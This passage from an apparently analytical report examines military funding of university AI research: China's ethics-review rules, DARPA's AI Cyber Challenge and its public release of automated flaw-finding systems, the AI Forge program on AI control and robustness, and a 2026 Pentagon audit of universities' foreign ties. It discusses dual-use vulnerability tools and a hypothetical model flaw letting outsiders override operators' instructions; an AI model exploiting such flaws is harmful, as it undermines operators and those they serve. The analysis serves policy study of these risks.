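Zhou, Sun and Zhou also doubt that the high-risk list will catch the right projects. They think it is unrealistic to expect researchers and universities to report their own projects, because researchers often avoid review, deliberately or not, and administrators miss things. They recommend regional committees for institutes that are too small or too secret to run their own, and stricter secrecy and conflict-of-interest rules for the outside experts. A regional committee with clearance would be a practical solution to the problem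 of the attack swarm, if the army agreed to use it.

Local governments have started to add detail to the national rules. Chongqing's December 2024 guidelines list the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need review, which is broader than the national wording. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot program for AI ethics review in provinces with national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted the program. Those are problems with consumer products, which suggests that weapons research is not the program's main focus.

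### Broad powers and limited independence

A Chinese ethics committee can consider what a technology is for and can refuse to let a project start. An IRB can also refuse to let a project start, but it can't consider what the technology is for. Stanford University's ethics panel only makes recommendations about funding. If a Chinese committee used its powers fully, it would be a stronger check on dangerous AI than anything most American universities have.

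The committees have a conflict of interest because the university that sets up and funds each one also benefits from the grants it reviews. American IRBs have a similar conflict, but university officials cannot overrule an IRB's rejection. The Chinese measures contain no equally clear rule, though they make it an offense to obstruct a review, and committee members can be punished for helping a project win approval dishonestly.

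The university is also the first to investigate its own violations. If its leaders are under suspicion, the ministry above them takes over. SESEC points out that the AI measures set no separate penalties and rely on existing laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and scientific research. Those laws seem better suited to punishing a leak of personal data than a reckless weapons project.

The Party's role makes it even harder for ethics committees to be independent. In a 2022 policy, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a frequent PLA contractor, put its Party group in charge of its ethics work. University leaders also answer to the Party. An ethics committee could still reject a careless experiment, since Party officials do not want accidents or scandals, but rejecting a well-run project that the Party considers important for national defense would take much more courage.

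Even a timid committee could do some good in reviewing the firefighting drones, because the team would have to write down what might go wrong and show that an operator can take control, and people outside the university would check the result. In reviewing the attack swarm, the committee might have to oppose its own university, its ministry and the army, possibly without having seen the full design.

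## The AI Cyber Challenge: releasing tools that find software flaws

In August 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, began publishing seven AI systems that find software flaws without human help and also repair them. The systems came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its civilian counterpart for health research. The program's purpose was to repair flaws, but an attacker could use the systems only to find them.

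Military money can also reach a campus as a prize. DARPA sponsored the contest under a statute on prize competitions, so a university team could win money by scoring high enough, without a grant or task order. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) opened the contest to people of all nationalities, as long as each team included at least one US citizen or permanent resident. The rules excluded people and organizations under US Treasury sanctions, a much lighter check on foreign ties than the security review for Pentagon grants.

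### A contest about repair

Hospitals, power companies and telephone networks depend on open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. DARPA wanted machines to find and fix flaws in this software faster than people can. Seven of the 42 teams that entered the challenge got through the semifinal in August 2024. The planned prizes came to $29.5 million: $1 million each for up to seven small businesses at the start, $2 million for each finalist, and $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three.

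For the final, the organizers planted flaws in copies of real programs. Some tasks required a system to search the whole program, and others only a recent change, as a developer would before accepting new code. The system had to prove a flaw was real by supplying an input that made the program fail, usually by crashing it. Then it had to write a repair that removed the flaw without breaking anything else. The scored round opened on June 26, 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and its system had almost no other access to the internet.

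The scoring favored defense. A repair earned three to six points, while proof of a flaw earned only one or two. Late answers earned less, and a team that submitted many wrong ones lost part of its score. The contest also did not require a working break-in. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, explains that machines in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had exploited flaws in simplified programs. A crash falls far short of a break-in, though it does show a skilled attacker where to look.

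### The results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced large gains over the semifinal:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a repair | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found, by DARPA's first count | 1 | 18 |

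DARPA at first gave the number of planted flaws in the final as 70, and some accounts still use the lower percentages that resulted.

The agency also advertised a cost of about $152 per task. A task was any successful submission, whether a repair, a proof of a flaw, or a correct judgment on someone else's report. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a slide deck by program manager Carney, puts the seven teams' total spending on computing and models at $359,000. Because the teams all worked on the same planted flaws, that is about $8,300 for each flaw that at least one team repaired. These figures exclude two years of salaries.

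Team Atlanta, led from Georgia Tech, won with 393 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of all seven systems and concluded that reliability explained most of the gap. Several rivals stopped working partway through, probably because they ran out of disk space or memory. In separate tests, an older technique that runs a program on many varied inputs found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without any language model. But six of the seven systems each found at least seven flaws that it missed, and this seems to be mostly because of language models.

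Even the two top-scoring teams got 16% to 21% of their repairs wrong. A bad repair can stop the crash but leave the underlying flaw in place, or it can change what the program does without anyone noticing.

Zhang and colleagues include members of the winning team, members of two other finalist teams, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the contest. ARPA-H and Team Atlanta helped pay for the study. The researchers still published unflattering results, including some about the winner.

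### Georgia Tech's team

Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, is a professor at Georgia Tech and a vice president of Samsung Research, part of the South Korean electronics company. The team's members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, POSTECH and KAIST, which was the target of the 2018 boycott over military AI. In the semifinal, Team Atlanta also listed the Georgia Tech Research Institute, one of the Pentagon's University Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs), but DARPA did not name the institute among the winners' institutions.

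Georgia Tech (2024) counted 25 team members before the semifinal, and 46 people signed the final technical report. The university describes them as students, faculty and alumni without saying how many were students. At least some students worked on central parts of the system. *DARPA AIxCC Winner!* (Park, 2025), an announcement by a POSTECH professor, names two students in a group that worked on generating repairs, mainly with AI models the group had customized. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, included six doctoral students from Northwestern University, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Safeguarding Critical Software Infrastructure through Novel AI Systems*.

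The challenge offered students military-funded work with few of the usual restrictions. Foreign students could join, and everyone knew who the sponsor was and that the code would become public. A student who thought the code should stay private had less say, because the whole team had to accept publication to compete in the final.

Kim told reporters that the team would give a large part of its winnings to Georgia Tech for further research, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025). Georgia Tech therefore had a financial interest in a contest that required publication, although the team may well have decided on the gift only after entering.

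### A release decided in advance

DARPA decided to require publication long before anyone knew how well the systems would work. The contest rules included an open-source requirement by October 2023, almost two years before the final. Under the March 2024 version, any team that accepted a semifinal prize or competed in the final had to publish its systems within two weeks of the final's end. Commercial products and a team's older intellectual property were exempt. Teams also had to give DARPA their source code, and DARPA could publish a finalist's system if the team failed to do so.

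A university that developed doubts about publication could therefore keep its team out of the final and give up the $2 million. Once it had taken the money and handed over the code, it had no practical way to stop publication. Directive 189 protects researchers' freedom to publish fundamental research, but DARPA required publication in this competition.

DARPA made its reasons public in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), which lists aims such as getting open-source projects to adopt AI security tools and seeding new software companies. Four systems were released on August 8, the day DARPA announced the winner. The other three had followed by late September, when the agency released *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the contest.

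The March 2024 rules did not make release depend on an assessment of misuse. The closest provision required small businesses seeking early funding to identify "any risks in their open-source strategy". That strategy counted for 10% of their score, and the risks could have been legal or commercial instead. Finalists had to submit a detailed plan for publication, but the rules did not require the plan to consider attackers. Other rules disqualified teams for malicious repairs or for hacking the contest's infrastructure, which protected the contest more than the public.

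DARPA may have assessed the danger privately, perhaps using classified information about what foreign hackers could already do. It also held back the contest's programs and data, which Carney's slides scheduled for release in October, "pending disclosure to maintainers". The agency had evidently considered the danger of revealing particular flaws, but its public documents show much less thought about the danger of giving everyone tools to find more.

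### Reporting the real flaws

The systems also found flaws that the organizers had not planted, in software that people were using. DARPA first counted 18, Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, and Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which helped manage the reports. Her figure is for issues that engineers had reproduced, including some that turned out not to matter for security.

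Ada Logics, a security firm, first repeated each failure to confirm it was genuine, which spared volunteers from sorting through unchecked AI reports. The fund, Ada Logics and Kudu Dynamics then privately sent the software's maintainers the proof, advice on fixing the flaw, and sometimes a repair that one of the systems had written. They kept the details secret until the maintainers released a fix or 90 days had passed, which is standard practice in computer security.

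Some maintainers had already fixed the flaws before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had given them testing code from the contest, which led to the same flaws being found again. That was a good outcome, but it also shows how easily people with similar tools can rediscover a flaw. Four of the systems were public before the reporting was finished, so an attacker could in principle have run them on the same programs and found flaws that were still unfixed.

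The danger was probably modest, because many of the systems depended on the contest's infrastructure and were hard to run elsewhere. DARPA could have reduced it further by holding back the code until the maintainers had their fixes, as it planned to do with the contest data. Defenders would then have waited perhaps three months longer for the code.

### Who reviewed the danger

Zhang and colleagues include an ethics statement that covers their study but not the decision to release the systems. They acknowledge that people could adapt the systems to attack software, or use the contest's data before users have installed repairs. They argue that the systems also repair flaws, and that publishing helps defenders more than attackers. They reached this judgment after talking to the teams, the organizers and the sponsoring agencies, all of whom had reasons to want the work published.

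The statement does not name a university committee that reviewed either the study or the contest. An institutional review board (IRB) would have had little to examine, since a program that searches code involves no human subjects. Georgia Tech could have reviewed the project another way without announcing it. But a university veto would have been useful only before the team accepted the semifinal prize, when the system was still fairly weak.

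### What defenders gained

There is good evidence that defenders have used the systems. After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered finalists another $1.4 million, up to $10,000 per project, for applying their technology to important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

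Some teams have published longer tallies, which may overlap with those 83. By Woeste's account, the team behind FuzzingBrain found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had repaired 36 of them. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and maintainers had repaired nine. Across both teams, maintainers had repaired 45 of 87 flaws. The rest may be waiting for a busy volunteer or may not be worth fixing, but teams are clearly finding flaws faster than maintainers are repairing them.

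Publication also let other people check and improve the work. Zhang and colleagues could compare each team's description of its system with what the code did. Team Atlanta developed a common framework, OSS-CRS, for running and combining such systems outside the contest. Diecks's *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* reports that the team's researchers examined 630 AI-written repairs by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated test. A hospital that installed such repairs without a human check could become less safe.

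The organizations that DARPA most wanted to help have been slow to respond. Theori, which came third, had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations when Cybersecurity Dive interviewed it in 2026. Some organizations did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use them. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices. Many companies will also benefit without doing anything, because their products contain open-source code that the teams have helped repair.

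### What attackers could gain

An attacker needs only one flaw that a defender has missed, and can search for it without the defender's permission. Once the tools are published, they also cannot be recalled. The contest required a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, and such licenses let anyone use the software for any purpose. When Chinese military researchers adapted Meta's model, Meta could at least cite its license terms, though they did little good.

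However, someone who downloads one of the published systems still needs a language model to use it. Most of the systems' ability came from commercial models, and about 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that sells access to its model can refuse suspicious requests or close an account. But an attacker could substitute a model that anyone can download, or buy access to a commercial one under a false name.

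Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, warned in Cybersecurity Dive that tools like these could give an advantage to attackers as well as defenders. When the first systems came out, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said adversaries were already using AI to amplify their attacks. If so, keeping the code private would have denied these tools to defenders as well as to attackers, who already had others.

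Companies' AI models have also improved greatly since the contest. Zhang and colleagues point to a jump in early 2026, including the "striking performance" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at finding and repairing flaws. They expect the contest's methods to remain useful with stronger models, but think those models will need simpler systems around them.

An attacker could still choose the published code because it costs less to use. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company hunting for flaws with Claude might spend $50,000 or $75,000 without realizing it, and learn little. Brunson's company makes one of the cheaper alternatives, so he has a commercial interest in that estimate. But if a small hospital can afford the contest's systems, many criminals can too.

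The 2025 release looks somewhat less dangerous in hindsight, because an attacker who can get a stronger model has less need of the contest's code. Together with the flaws that defenders have repaired, this suggests that publication was probably the right choice. But DARPA committed to publication before it could know that, and its March 2024 rules would have required a team to publish even a far more powerful system. A university team that built a system comparable to Claude Mythos Preview would have had two weeks to publish it, whereas Anthropic was free to decide that its model was too dangerous to release publicly.

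## AI Forge: military funding for AI safety research

The Pentagon also funds university research on making AI safer, which is harder to object to than research on improving target recognition. On June 1, 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university science, announced AI Forge. The program supports research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack.

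The White House had called for such a program in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The third partner is a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI systems and works with the companies that make them. It was called CAISI at the launch and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The research agenda

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies have little commercial reason to solve some of the military's problems. Its report *AI Forge*, which sets the research agenda, gives the example of systems that act faster than people can supervise them, in situations where a mistake can kill. The report lists 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas. Interpretability research is meant to explain why an AI system did what it did. Control research is meant to make systems do what people intend,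 and to let people correct them when they don't. Adversarial robustness research deals with deliberate attacks, such as tampering with the data a system learns from.

A hospital or a bank would also want most of this research. The military purpose is clearest in the conditions that DARPA attaches. Several challenges call for safeguards that do not make a system worse at its mission, and one is based on the view that the benefits of letting systems keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks. A professor could propose a safer way to do that, but a proposal arguing that the military shouldn't do it would probably fall outside the program. None of the 15 challenges is about when the military should not use AI.

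The agenda came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and other officials. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), by DARPA's program manager, lists no universities among the participants, so companies and officials seem to have chosen the research questions before professors could apply to work on them.

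DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months. The second version has nine challenges in four areas, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the program's contractor-run home page. The new area, assurance, covers how to check difficult results from AI and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA first approached universities with a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which offered no money but let the agency build a list of interested institutions. Each university could send one response, authorized by its provost, its vice president for research or someone of similar rank, and professors could not respond on their own. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office gathered details of expertise and facilities from across the campus for a joint response, according to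 the university's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. University leaders therefore had to decide at the outset whether to take part, whereas professors usually initiate ordinary grant applications.

DARPA required universities to answer yes or no to whether they could support research involving controlled unclassified information (CUI) and classified research. It also asked whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days. Those that had not were to explain which terms slowed them down, and DARPA gave publication restrictions as an example. A university that refuses such restrictions on principle may have worried about looking like a difficult partner, though the questions do not show that DARPA planned secret projects.

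Nearly 130 responses came in by the June 22 deadline. DARPA took this as proof of urgent national demand, although a response was at most eight pages long and did not commit a university to anything. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions, including Johns Hopkins, MIT, Howard, Georgia Tech and the US Military Academy at West Point.

The terms of the first funding cycle were narrower than those in the request:

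| | Request for information, June 2026 | First funding cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a project | $750,000 to $3 million or more | Up to $1.5 million |
| Length | Up to a year | 12 months |
| Citizenship | Key personnel expected to be US citizens or permanent residents | Required of project leaders and co-leaders only |
| Results | Shared among members, preferably as open source | A permissive open-source license |
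| Secrecy | Questions about capacity for CUI and classified work | Fundamental research only |

Foreign students and researchers can work on a project, but each needs a written justification for participating and approval before taking part in the pitch stage. Permanent residents can lead projects, but they must also file the form and upload identity documents. These requirements may be awkward for MIT, whose policy is not to single out foreign students for restrictions once they have arrived.

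University Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs) and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) cannot take part in AI Forge. Johns Hopkins could therefore apply, but its Applied Physics Laboratory could not. The exclusion keeps the work on campus, where students can join it and the university's ordinary rules on publication apply.

### Who chooses the projects

The AI Forge forum is made up of universities, AI companies and government agencies. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum and signs the subcontracts, but a Governing Council picks the projects. A university may submit one proposal per cycle, with a five-page summary and a letter of endorsement from its administration. The council invites the teams it favors to a "Pitch Day", chooses the winners, and sees a demonstration of their results when the projects end.

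DARPA leads the council and NSF co-leads it. The AI companies form a Scientific Advisory Board, and a separate National Security Advisory Board contributes problems and possible uses. GovSignals also lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, US Cyber Command, and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The public material does not name the council's individual members or explain how much say the companies have in choosing projects.

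DARPA tells the companies that AI Forge will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". A company could then influence the tests that later determine whether the government trusts its products. But there are good reasons to involve the companies, since they have the computing power and the most capable models, and few universities could afford either.

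So far there is little public evidence of a difference between NSF and DARPA, although NSF might be expected to represent civilian science. NSF announced the program in almost the same words as DARPA.

The published questions and answers for applicants do not mention a review of how others might misuse the results. The full solicitation has a section on evaluation criteria that may cover misuse, or the council may consider it in private.

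It is also unclear what the program has funded. The first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but the forum's site showed no active projects or published results. On November 25, the home page still gave October 23 as the date for the next schedule. There was no public sign of an award by early December. Riverside could have signed subcontracts without announcing them, and a project that began in the autumn would have little to publish yet.

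DARPA wants the program to produce people as well as results. Marge's chart of the forum includes a "talent pool" and security clearances for facilities, arranged through DARPA. In a separate program for young professors, DARPA now offers up to an extra $350,000 to support a graduate student who is a US citizen or another "US person", partly to expand the supply of "clearable personnel". A student on an AI Forge project who did not want to work in defense could decline a security clearance later, but leaving the project would be as hard as it is for a student on any other military grant.

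### Does "basic research" hide the military purpose?

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that the Pentagon's funding calls draw academics into war-fighting while letting them think of their work as pure science. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon. After discarding all but the PDF files, they had 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search and sort these, then read a selection closely.

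The best examples in AI Forge come from programs that the Pentagon labels basic research. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the Pentagon invited "blue sky" ideas with no product in mind, but also wanted them to relate to long-term national security needs and to train students for the defense workforce. In a call to historically Black colleges and universities, the Army suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. The fellowship's neuroscience section at first described devices that connect brains to machines as a way to help people recover from brain injuries, but in later calls it described them as a way to connect soldiers to AI.

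Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" because they can tell themselves that their work has no particular use. Universities make similar distinctions. Carnegie Mellon's computer science school counted an autonomous military vehicle named Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not put weapons on it.

The evidence supports part of this argument. The calls show what the Pentagon hoped to get, and that research labeled "basic" can still be closely tied to combat. They do not show what professors believed, because Widder and colleagues did not interview the researchers or examine the grants that followed. The calls are also fairly open about military uses, and a professor who read the one on laser sensing would have seen the reference to artillery. Any researchers who were misled about the purpose of their work probably misled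 themselves, or were students whose professor never showed them the call.

The complaint that military sponsors conceal their aims mostly does not apply to AI Forge. The program's report refers to "warfighting functions" in the first lines of its argument, and nearly every public description of the program includes the words "national security." A professor who applies cannot plausibly claim not to know what DARPA wants. But a doctoral student who joins later to study why models make mistakes may never read the report.

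DARPA (2026) still calls the work "fundamental AI research". In this case the label helps by making it harder for the sponsor to keep the results for itself.

Another part of the critique fits AI Forge much better. Widder and colleagues found a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a call praises a technology's progress, admits that it does not yet work well enough for the military, and offers money to close the gap. For example, a 2021 call praised a machine learning method for its success at chess and Go but doubted that it would work on practical problems. DARPA introduces AI Forge in the same way, saying that commercial AI is advancing at a breathtaking pace but the military cannot yet rely on it, so universities should help. DARPA does not raise the possibility that some military jobs will never suit AI.

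Calling research "safety" work could also give researchers the same moral comfort as calling it "basic". A professor who would refuse to work on a targeting system might gladly work on making AI more reliable, even if the military then used the results in one. Nobody appears to have asked AI Forge's applicants how they think about this.

### The case for taking the money

Safety research can be useful whoever pays for it. A method that shows why a model made a mistake works just as well in a hospital as in a command post, and if the researchers publish it under an open license, the hospital can use it for free. A boycott by safety researchers would probably not stop the military from using AI, but it would leave the military with AI that it understands less well.

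The money may also be hard to replace. Companies do safety research, but they have less reason to work on problems that do not affect sales, and they choose what to publish. The Federation of American Scientists has urged the government to make AI assurance and security a research priority and to draw on the expertise of agencies such as DARPA. Professors in AI Forge would get access to computing power and advanced models that an ordinary grant might not cover.

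The weakness in this case is that better safeguards can lead to wider use. DARPA expects the research to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. If commanders are holding back a system because it is unreliable, a successful project could remove their reason for caution. The system might then be used for many more decisions, even if it makes fewer mistakes per decision.

The effect of safety research therefore depends largely on whether the military would wait for safer AI. Older funding calls suggest that it once might have. In calls from 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and in several it told applicants not to use it. Widder and colleagues found that from about 2020, the Pentagon treated AI as inevitable in its calls while still listing serious flaws. In 2026, it seems more likely that the military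 has stopped waiting, since the White House is pressing the Pentagon to field autonomous weapons faster. If so, safety research is more likely to prevent accidents than to cause them.

That is a good reason for a professor to take part, but not for universities to let the sponsor define safety. Military funders will favor research on whether a system obeys its operator over research on what the operator should be allowed to order. A perfectly controllable weapon can still carry out an unlawful attack. Universities that want research on what operators should be allowed to order will need other funding, because the topic is not on DARPA's list.

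### Withholding a dangerous finding

Safety researchers look for weaknesses, and some of what they find could help an attacker. Suppose an AI Forge team discovers a flaw in a widely used model that lets outsiders override its operators' instructions. Hospitals use the model to sort patients' messages, and the Army uses it to plan deliveries. Publishing the details would warn the hospitals and the Army, but it could also help criminals exploit the flaw.

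The team could normally publish, because the project is fundamental research. Under Directive 189, the government would have to classify the finding to keep it secret, and it could do so after seeing the result. The professor would then be unable to publish the paper, and a foreign student on the team could lose access to their own work.

A subcontract might let the sponsor intervene less visibly. Riverside could require a team to submit papers before publication, or to warn the forum about serious flaws. A right to review a paper for a few weeks would be reasonable, but a right to block publication would be hard to reconcile with the program's requirement that the work be fundamental research. The subcontracts are not public, so it is unclear whether they include either right.

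The company that made the model would want to hear about a flaw first, and it should, because only the company can fix it. It may also have given the team access on condition that researchers report flaws privately. But a company with a seat on the advisory board has an interest in delaying disclosure, especially if the flaw is embarrassing or expensive to fix.

Some government sponsors have a different conflict of interest. If the same flaw affected Chinese models, Cyber Command might prefer to keep it secret and use it. Members of the forum are meant to share intellectual property and see early versions of software, so intelligence agencies and competing companies could learn about the flaw long before the hospitals did.

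CAISSI might be the best place to take such a finding. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main government contact for AI testing and already evaluates AI for national security risks. However, its agreements with companies are voluntary, and no public AI Forge rule tells teams to report flaws to CAISSI. The center is also responsible for protecting American companies from foreign regulation it considers unnecessary, which could make it reluctant to publicize their failures.

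The 90-day limit on secrecy that the AI Cyber Challenge used for software flaws may not work as well for AI models. A company might need to retrain a model to remove a weakness, and even then might not remove it completely. Nobody can update every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

Riverside and the universities could settle most of this before a project starts. A subcontract could specify whom the team must tell, how long the other parties may delay publication, and who decides if they disagree. Whoever decides should neither sell the model nor want to exploit its flaws. No public AI Forge document includes such a clause. If the subcontracts don't either, the first decision would fall to the professor leading the project, who might be preparing an application for the next cycle.

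## The 2026 Pentagon audit of 30 universities

Although AI Forge has no public rule on what a team should do with a dangerous discovery, the Pentagon has detailed rules on which foreign institutions its researchers may work with. It took unusually strong action to enforce them on August 17, 2026, when it announced that it had ordered 30 universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list. The order also covered groups linked to renamed Confucius Institutes, Chinese-backed language and culture centers that once operated on many American campuses.

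The universities had two weeks from the announcement to report their findings and what they had done about them, including ending "problematic partnerships". The Department of War required this for universities to be eligible for future federal research funding. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* noted that losing money from funders such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research could close whole research groups or departments.

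### The list and the ban

The Section 1286 list is named after a section of the 2019 defense act. The current version came out on July 23, 2026, according to a Department of War (2026) press release, although its title refers to fiscal year 2025. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* has 130 entries, of which 88 are in China, 33 in Russia and nine in Iran.

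Many entries are obvious choices, such as PLA academies and the Seven Sons of National Defense, including Beihang. Others are large civilian universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The list includes Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy but not Tsinghua as a whole, despite the university's AI contracts with the army. This policy center has held unofficial talks on military AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

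In the 2026 defense act, Congress renewed the ban on funding fundamental research with these institutions. Its exact reach is a little uncertain. *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary by the Association of American Universities, describes it as applying when an individual receives support from a listed institution, while the Pentagon describes it as applying to joint research and to the use of a listed institution's equipment. Under either description, the ban concerns research that the Pentagon pays for. It does not forbid a professor to work with Beihang on something else with other money, though doing so can complicate the professor's next Pentagon proposal.

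### How officials judge a proposal

Pentagon officials use a decision matrix to decide what to do about the foreign ties that a security review turns up (Department of War, 2026). They do not give proposals a numerical risk score. Some findings rule out an award. Others require "mitigation", meaning steps to reduce the risk, which officials choose case by case. The Pentagon has used a matrix since June 2023 and issued the latest version on March 9, 2026, to take effect within 60 days, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War issues updated risk matrix for fundamental research* (2026).

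For a professor who wants a grant to study image recognition, the results might look like this:

| What officials learn | Result |
|---|---|
| The professor plans to do part of the project with a Beihang laboratory | Prohibited, unless an assistant secretary grants a waiver |
| The professor currently belongs to a "malign" foreign talent program | Prohibited |
| The professor received Chinese government funding two years ago | Mitigation required |
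| The professor wrote a paper with someone at Beihang three years ago | Mitigation required, but not a reason to reject the proposal |
| The professor's only foreign ties are with people and institutions that raise none of these concerns | No action |
| The finished software could help a drone choose its own targets | Not a factor |

The matrix is more moderate than the Pentagon's "zero tolerance" language. It describes international collaboration as important to fundamental research, and it does not count past study at a listed university as an affiliation. It also gives professors a fairly clear idea of what officials are looking for, which no Pentagon rule on dangerous research does.

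### The 30 universities and the October result

An official named all 30 universities to DefenseScoop for its article *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*. They range from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley to Drake University in Iowa and Northeastern State University in Tahlequah, Oklahoma. Nobody has publicly explained why the Pentagon chose them.

At least five of the 30 universities host a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC): Johns Hopkins, MIT, Penn State, the University of Southern California and the University of Texas at Austin. The order concerned the universities' foreign ties and added nothing public to the sponsors' five-year reviews of the centers' own work.

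On October 19 the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the ties to listed institutions that the audits had identified. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* that the universities had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some of these were precautionary and ended relationships with institutions that were not on the list. The announcement did not indicate that any of the 30 would lose money. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that more audits could follow.

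Officials praised seven universities, including three of the UARC hosts (Penn State, Southern California and Texas), for going further than they had to. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, commended them for not "settling for minimum compliance", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). This praise gives other universities a reason to end ties that the law allows.

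The audit clearly changed what universities did within about two months, but how much it improved security is harder to tell. A "termination-related action" could mean closing a busy joint laboratory or ending an exchange agreement that nobody had used for years. No public breakdown by field exists, so the number of AI projects among the 80 is unknown.

### The universities' objections

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth (*Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*, 2026) that the council had helped the first Trump administration develop the list and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She also worried that the government would hold universities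 responsible for partnerships older than the list.

In its *Department of War communication*, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign promised to cooperate but defended "transparent and secure" international work as good for American innovation. China's embassy accused the United States of politicizing normal academic exchange.

In *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, the lawyers Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) advised universities to find out what legal authority the Pentagon was relying on and to write down their reasons for keeping lower-risk relationships. They did not think universities should end foreign ties automatically. This advice is sensible but hard for a large university to follow in two weeks, because hundreds of professors may have arranged their own collaborations, and documenting why a doubtful relationship is harmless takes longer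 than ending it.

Supporters of the audit think universities have had plenty of time to comply. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that universities that repeatedly ignore basic security guidelines should face real consequences (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Recent research partly supports his view.

### Joint papers with Chinese defense laboratories

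For their February 2026 study of joint papers, Stoff and colleagues started with more than 200 Chinese laboratories that they knew or suspected did defense work, and collected every Chinese and English name they could find for each. They then searched a large database for scientific papers published since 2019 with at least one author at an American institution and one at a listed laboratory. They left out papers with more than 15 authors, because the American and Chinese contributors might never have dealt with each other, and checked that China had officially designated each remaining laboratory for defense work.

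Of the remaining 1,793 papers, 313 (17%) credited US federal funding. Three laboratories specializing in metals and other materials, and one that models nuclear weapons, accounted for nearly 37% of all the papers. AI was among the other subjects, but the study is mainly evidence about materials science.

The study's best-known figure, $943.5 million in federal funding, is the total value of the grants that the papers credited. A large grant can support dozens of papers, so much of the money presumably paid for work with no Chinese partner. Stoff and colleagues consider the figure too low because some papers leave out their funding or do not give a grant number. Both problems affect the figure, and the true cost of the joint work could be well below $943.5 million.

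Joint papers are also a crude measure of what China gained, because they do not show whether the authors shared a laboratory or only exchanged emails, and they may appear years after the work. Stoff runs a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter research security. But the central finding, which does not depend on the dollar figure, is that American researchers kept publishing with laboratories that exist to serve China's military, and that the number of papers fell only modestly in 2024, after years of official warnings.

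The Pentagon audited only four of the 15 universities with the most joint papers: Delaware, Penn State, Berkeley and MIT. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, which had the most, was not among the 30 audited. Its 88 joint papers came largely from one senior professor's long collaboration with a group at Central South University. The Pentagon may have chosen universities for reasons other than joint papers, including secret ones, since the audit covered many institutions besides defense laboratories.

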